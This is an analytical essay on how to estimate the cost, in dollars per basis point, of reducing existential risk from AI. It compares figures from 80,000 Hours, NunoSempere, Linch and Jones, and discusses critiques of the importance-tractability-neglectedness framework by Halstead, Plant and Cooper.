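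Averaging the reduction per dollar gives most of the weight to the optimistic cases. In the two-price example, the $1 million case supplies 50 of the 50.5 basis points, so a modelling mistake there would remove nearly all of the project's apparent value. Linch (2022) proposes a new grantmaking fund in *.01% Fund* and considers the worry that asking applicants for such estimates could lead the fund to back projects that "collectively save like 10 Earths". Linch thinks the worry is overstated, partly because intuitive judgements have the same bias in a less visible form.

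A price per basis point can stop making sense when work might raise the risk. Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 60% chance of removing three basis points and a 40% chance of adding three. The expected reduction is 0.6 basis points, so each basis point costs about $17 million. At even odds, the expected reduction is zero and the price is undefined. If harm is more likely than benefit, the price is negative and gets closer to zero as the expected damage grows, so ranking projects by price would be meaningless. Basis points per dollar avoid this problem because projects expected to raise the risk score below zero.

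Work meant to reduce AI risk could increase it instead. Wiblin warned that strategy work could easily do more harm than good, for example by encouraging an arms race. NunoSempere points out that the rationality community, which has close ties to AI safety, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. His estimates for safety research count only its positive effects. Linch thought that people working on AI mostly lacked the strategic clarity to say confidently whether they were increasing or decreasing the risk, and planned to direct the fund mainly towards other areas.

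### Other costs, and what funders would pay

The figures below run from $1.8 million to $20 billion per basis point, but some are costs and others are willingness to pay.

| Figure | Dollars per basis point | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' 2017 scores | $3.2 million | Cost across a doubling of the budget |
| NunoSempere, technical AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Average cost so far, if the research helps |
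| NunoSempere, ambitious threshold | $5.4 million | Willingness to pay |
| Linch, target for the proposed fund | $100 million to $1 billion | Willingness to pay |
| NunoSempere, weak threshold | $3 billion | Willingness to pay |
| Open Philanthropy, as NunoSempere reports it | $20 billion | Willingness to pay, compared with global health |

To estimate the cost of reducing risk, NunoSempere assumes that the whole AI safety community has removed between one and 200 basis points of risk, and that 300 to 10,000 people have worked for three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each. Dividing the total cost by the total reduction gives an average, which understates the cost of removing the next basis point if returns are diminishing. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, suspected that the community was smaller and had reduced more risk than NunoSempere assumed, but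 that each person cost more.

NunoSempere also quotes a cost of $1.6 million to $4 million from the default settings of a model by the research group Rethink Priorities. He describes those settings as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. But if that reduction is absolute, it equals 60 basis points, and the cost should be about $130 million to $330 million per basis point.

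In 2021, Linch asked on the EA Forum how much the movement should be willing to spend for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk, and answered with a range based on intuition about the available grants. Linch then proposed a fund to give early money to projects that could reduce the risk by at least one basis point at that price, counting people's time as well as dollars. Six months later, there were no real plans to launch the fund. By then, Linch had called the numbers "off-the-cuff" and worried that other people would rely too heavily on them.

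One commenter on the proposal pointed out that the number of basis points a project removes depends on the other risks the world faces. Eliminating an independent 1% risk removes 100 basis points if there are no other risks, but only one basis point if the others have a 99% chance of causing a catastrophe. The correction is probably modest for AI. If other risks add up to 10%, the cost per basis point rises by about a ninth.

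NunoSempere published his thresholds in July 2026 but wrote them years earlier. For the ambitious threshold, he divided the money available for reducing existential risk, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, by a total risk of 7% to 30%. At that price, funders could afford to remove all of the risk. For the weak threshold, he imagined a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and takes the risk from 100% to zero. He would definitely not fund a project priced above the weak threshold, because its approach couldn't solve the problem even with an effort on that scale.

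Open Philanthropy used the $20 billion figure to address a different question, namely when reducing existential risk would still beat spending on global health. A funder can accept that comparison and still expect to find ways to reduce the risk by a basis point for much less.

The $3.2 million price from 2017 would meet even the ambitious threshold. The $180 million price, based on 2026 giving, is more than 30 times that threshold, though still near the bottom of Linch's range. But the threshold rises with the money available, and the giving expected for 2026 alone is a fifth of $9 billion, the middle of NunoSempere's range.

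## Objections to multiplying the factors, and the replies

The $3.2 million price depends on multiplying three estimates. In 2019 John Halstead, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argued that anyone who can make those estimates doesn't need to multiply them.

### Is the split circular?

Halstead's argument runs as follows.

1. People turn to the ITN framework when they find it hard to estimate marginal cost-effectiveness directly.
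2. On 80,000 Hours' definitions, the three factors multiply to give marginal cost-effectiveness, so anyone who has all three knows what another $1 million would achieve.
3. Whoever can fill in the factors is therefore not in the position that the framework is for, and has no reason to work out neglectedness separately.

Halstead finds the looser definitions no better. If tractability means cost-effectiveness, it is already the quantity being estimated, and the other factors are not needed. If it means how much of a problem a given sum would solve, multiplying it by importance gives cost-effectiveness without neglectedness. He adds that 80,000 Hours' scores must commit it to a cost-effectiveness estimate for every problem it has ranked, whether or not it states one.

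One commenter replied that answering three separate questions can be easier than estimating cost-effectiveness directly. The commenter would struggle to say how much good $1,000 does in technical AI safety research, but felt somewhat more confident about how good a full solution would be, how much of the problem a doubling of money or researchers would solve, and how much the field already spends. A silly answer to one of these questions is also easier to notice than a silly final figure.

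Halstead's conclusion doesn't follow from his first two steps. We can know the length and width of a floor without knowing its area, and multiplying them is still useful. His argument does show that splitting the estimate into factors helps only if we know the factors better than the whole. For AI risk, we certainly know the budget better than the whole. We may also know the size of the risk better, since many people have tried to forecast it, though they disagree widely.

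Solvability is harder to defend. Another commenter couldn't see why the effect of a 10% budget increase should be easier to estimate than the effect of $100, since both seem to require some idea of what it would cost to solve AI safety. The two questions are indeed the same once we know the budget. If spending $10 million solves 1% of a problem, the first $1 million solves about 0.1%, or slightly more because of diminishing returns.

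But we have a better starting guess for the effect of a doubling than for the effect of $1 million. If returns are logarithmic, and Kwa is right that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability, we can narrow down s before we know much about a field. The share that $1 million would solve also varies with the size of the budget, which is 30,000 times as large for global health as it was for AI risk in 2017. The reply to Halstead therefore succeeds when s comes from general evidence about how problems respond to effort, but fails when an assessor guesses what $1 million would do and then converts the guess into a percentage per doubling. *ITN 201* calls this kind of reasoning "conclusion-laundering" because it makes the author's opinion look like a calculation.

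Splitting the estimate into factors also makes disagreements easier to find. Two people who had guessed the 2017 and 2022 prices directly might have thought they nearly agreed, even if they had very different risks and budgets in mind.

### The Founders Pledge version

Halstead would keep the three criteria in some form. He and his colleagues define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra unit of resources, such as a dollar, whereas 80,000 Hours defines it per doubling of resources. On a graph of good done against total resources, importance is the curve's maximum height, and present spending is our position along the horizontal axis. The shape of the curve depends on everything else that makes progress easy or hard, including opposition to the work, political and economic incentives, and how much coordination a solution requires. Under this definition, neglectedness is one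 of several factors that affect tractability.

An assessor first divides each problem's importance by the current spending on it, then compares the problems on the other influences and judges whether those differences are large enough to change the order. Suppose that solving problem A would remove a 2% risk and the world spends $20 million on it, while solving problem B would remove a 1% risk and the world spends $100 million on it. A's ratio is ten times B's, so A ranks first unless B would be more than ten times as tractable at the same level of funding.

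This method can rank problems without anyone putting a number on tractability, but without that number it can't estimate a cost. Reducing risk by one basis point might cost $1 million through A and $5 million through B, or $1 billion and $5 billion. Even the ranking is often unclear. Halstead's example is nuclear power, which gets much less attention than renewable energy but is arguably less popular at any level of funding. He leaves such cases to judgement, and thinks we should expect rough results from a method for problems we know little about.

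The commenter who defended the three questions also objected to this version, because assessors have to "pretend" they don't know how neglected a problem is while they judge the other influences. That is difficult because most evidence about a field comes from its present state. If researchers keep finding promising projects, the problem may be easy, or they may be the first to look. Halstead suggests imagining that both problems have the same funding, or comparing their average tractability. The commenter would score only importance and tractability, and let neglectedness affect the tractability score as much as the case warrants. Assessors could then use everything they know and wouldn't have to assume diminishing returns. But they would have to judge the share of the problem solved per dollar, which the commenter had found too hard for AI safety.

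80,000 Hours' definition avoids the pretence if returns are logarithmic, because s then doesn't depend on the size of the budget.

### Direct estimates

Where possible, Halstead would skip the criteria and directly estimate what a particular sum achieves. This saves time because it doesn't require knowing the size of the whole problem or its present budget. It also doesn't rely on diminishing returns. As an example, he points to Jason Matheny's analysis of a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids. Halstead gives the result as $2.50 per life saved, far cheaper than almost anything in global health.

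A low cost per life saved doesn't necessarily mean a low cost per basis point of risk reduction. Suppose extinction would prevent eight quadrillion future lives, and a $20 billion system would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. The system would save eight billion lives in expectation, at $2.50 each, but lowering the risk by a full basis point at the same rate would cost $2 trillion.

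Nick Bostrom's lower-bound argument requires even less information. He takes a low estimate of how much life a technologically mature civilisation could support and gives it only a 1% chance of being correct. Even then, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. Halstead infers that we only need a lower bound on what our work achieves. A lower bound could be enough to choose between working on existential risk and malaria, if we accept Bostrom's valuation and are confident that the work does more good than harm. It can't help a donor choose between two safety projects, because both would exceed it.

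Halstead extends the asteroid result to AI. He says most experts think work on AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons is much more cost-effective than asteroid defence, so if asteroid defence is more cost-effective than global health work, AI work must be too. But the experts' comparison is itself a judgement about how cost-effective AI work is, and the asteroid calculation does not support it.

A break-even calculation is more useful for AI. Halstead takes one from the development economist Lant Pritchett, who puts the cost of employing all the world's economists for 50 years at $300 billion and the extra output from China's change of economic strategy at $14 trillion. If economists raised the probability of that change by four percentage points, they did more good per dollar than an anti-poverty programme that returned $1.72 for each dollar invested. Similarly, at $100 million per basis point,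 the bottom of Linch's range, the $1.8 billion of giving to AI safety expected in 2026 would have to remove 18 basis points of risk to break even, or 1.8% of a 10% risk. Judging whether it will pass that threshold is easier than estimating the exact reduction, but still requires a view on tractability.

The same gap appears in a formal economic model. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk, counting only the lives of people already alive. The best amount satisfies

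```
spending on risk / consumption  =  effectiveness  ×  risk  ×  value of life
```

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk of extinction falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of average consumption. Using figures meant as lower bounds, Jones multiplies an effectiveness of 0.01 by a 1% risk and a value of life of 180 years, which gives 1.8%. The 180 years comes from the $10 million that American policymakers commonly assign to a life. The 0.01 is only a number that Jones finds plausible. It is close to Wiblin's guess, since under logarithmic returns it means that doubling spending removes about 0.7% of the risk.

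The full model measures effectiveness differently. In its baseline, spending could eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum, a reduction of 25 basis points. American GDP is about $31 trillion, based on Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school that puts 1% of it at $310 billion. The average price is therefore about $1.2 trillion per basis point. The first basis point costs about $0.9 trillion, almost 300,000 times the 2017 price for AI risk.

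Most of that gap comes from the assumed shape of returns. In Jones's model, each dollar removes a fixed proportion of the remaining eliminable risk, so the first billion dollars does hardly more than any later billion. Under logarithmic returns, the early millions do far more than later ones. Raising the 2017 budget from $10 million to $31 trillion, about the size of the American economy, would take about 22 doublings. At 1% each, these would solve 22% of the problem, close to the 25% in Jones's baseline. The two sets of assumptions give very different results for the much smaller sums that donors actually have.

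Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. On average, the best policy was to spend 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations it was to spend nothing. These results depend on how the simulations represent uncertainty about the effectiveness of spending. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending is worthwhile only if a year's GDP would eliminate at least about 15% of the eliminable risk. Jones draws the percentage eliminated evenly from 0% to 99%, so only about 15% of the draws fall below that cutoff. If the draws were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 99%, as in the box model, about 80% would fall below it. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," Jones told Gilson, but maintained that it is far more than we spend now.

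*ITN 201* suggests a more concrete approach: imagining who the extra money would employ. Doubling technical work on catastrophic AI risks might add around 400 people like those already in the field, along with the organisations to support them. We could then look at what the field achieved last year and expect the newcomers to achieve about as much, or perhaps half as much if returns are diminishing. This bases the estimate on actual work instead of an abstract percentage, but someone who wants a price per basis point must still decide how much that work lowered the probability of catastrophe.

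### Rating a cause by its best interventions

The philosopher Michael Plant doubts that we can rate a cause separately from the interventions within it. He argues that we can only estimate the three factors by considering particular solutions, and that these should be the best ones we know of, since we want to do the most good. On this view, "poverty is a higher priority than climate change" means that the best ways we know to reduce poverty do more good per dollar than the best ways we know to tackle climate change.

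Plant accepts that we can reject a cause without examining its solutions if the problem is impossible to solve, if other people will solve it anyway, or if it is tiny. For the remaining causes, he recommends a quick estimate of the best solutions, then explicit calculations. He worries that a cause may score low only because the assessor failed to think of a good intervention, and that people then stop looking for one.

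The box model gives a value for s without naming a solution, which partly answers Plant's question about where the numbers come from. But that value is an average over approaches, so he is right that a donor choosing between grants has to look at the interventions.

His other objection is to the ratio of importance to present spending. Suppose a great deal of money goes to reducing poverty and every poor person is equally cheap to help. If helping one particular person who receives no aid counts as a cause, present spending on it is zero and its ratio is infinite, although by assumption this person is no better a target for aid than any other poor person.

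Halstead replied that zero spending is an edge case. He pointed out that price elasticities also break down at zero, and economists still find them useful. He said we have to restrict what we count as a problem, but that comparing malaria with diabetes by scale and neglectedness still makes sense. His reply answers the objection about zero spending, but leaves open which restrictions to apply when spending is merely low.

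### *Against neglectedness*

Sasha Cooper's 2017 essay *Against neglectedness* had already criticized the 80,000 Hours formula. Cooper notes that solvability is undefined if nobody has worked on a problem, because any percentage increase on zero is still zero. One commenter replied that the formula is meant for additions that are small compared with existing resources, and that we can use absolute amounts in other cases.

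Cooper also objects that the percentage increase depends on how much other people have given. A $100 gift to a charity that has received $100,000 raises its total by 0.1%, while a $200 gift to one that has received $1 million raises it by only 0.02%. The gift doubles, but the percentage increase falls by a factor of five, and the neglectedness term, which is the percentage increase per dollar, falls by a factor of ten. If returns are logarithmic, this is the right result, because the larger gift achieves less when the two problems are otherwise alike. The objection matters only where returns aren't logarithmic, and Cooper argues that we often have no good reason to assume that they are.

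Some problems yield nearly all their value only when the solution is complete. Cooper's examples include vaccines and making advanced AI safe. If a solution takes a fixed amount of work and we know that amount, every hour is equally necessary and the early hours aren't worth more than the late ones. But if we don't know the amount, the box model gives diminishing returns even though all the value arrives at once.

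In large fields, returns may diminish slowly because there is so much to do, and early work can make later work more productive by showing where the best opportunities are. People also don't reliably take the best opportunities first. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, Cooper counted four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider by far the most important near-term problem in that area. A large total budget is therefore poor evidence that the good projects have already been funded. Cooper criticizes 80,000 Hours for listing the American government's $8 billion a year of direct spending on climate change as an argument against working on the problem.

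Cooper went further in the comments, arguing that if people chose causes rationally, a crowded cause would probably be crowded because it was worth working on. Another commenter replied that people think much more carefully about what to do within a cause than about which cause to choose. Neglectedness is a useful signal to the extent that this is true. If other funders avoid a problem because they have looked at it and found nothing worth doing, a small budget should lower our estimate of s, and multiplying by a fixed s would make a poor opportunity look cost-effective.

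### Where one problem ends and another begins

The difficulty behind Plant's example can also arise when the budget is above zero. Suppose that an existential risk of 3% receives $10 million and that doubling the budget would solve 1% of the problem. The extra $10 million would remove three basis points of risk, at a cost of about $3.3 million per basis point.

We can divide the problem into two halves that each account for 1.5 percentage points of the risk, one with a budget of $9 million and the other with $1 million. If we leave solvability at 1% for both, doubling either budget removes 1.5 basis points of risk, which costs $6 million per basis point in the better-funded half and $0.67 million in the neglected one. A smaller part with 0.3 percentage points of the risk and a budget of $10,000 would seem to cost only $33,000 per basis point, and that cost approaches zero as the part's budget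 does.

These prices may be right. If the halves are separate research questions, equally hard as far as anyone knows, the neglected one is the better buy, and the $3.3 million average would lead a donor to overlook it. But perhaps the same research reduces both halves of the risk, and funders happened to label most of it as work on the first. Another dollar would then do the same good under either label, and both prices should be $3.3 million.

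We can get that result by reassessing solvability. Doubling both budgets must still remove three basis points in total, so the two solvabilities have to add up to 2%. Many pairs satisfy this condition.

| Solvability, $9 million half | Solvability, $1 million half | Price, $9 million half | Price, $1 million half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | $6 million | $0.67 million |
| 1.8% | 0.2% | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
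| 1.9% | 0.1% | $3.2 million | $6.7 million |

In the last row, the neglected half is less cost-effective. All the solvabilities in the table lie well within Kwa's hundredfold range, so we can't use that rule to determine which row is correct. To choose the second row, we would have to know that a dollar removes as much risk in one half as in the other, which is a direct estimate of their relative cost-effectiveness.
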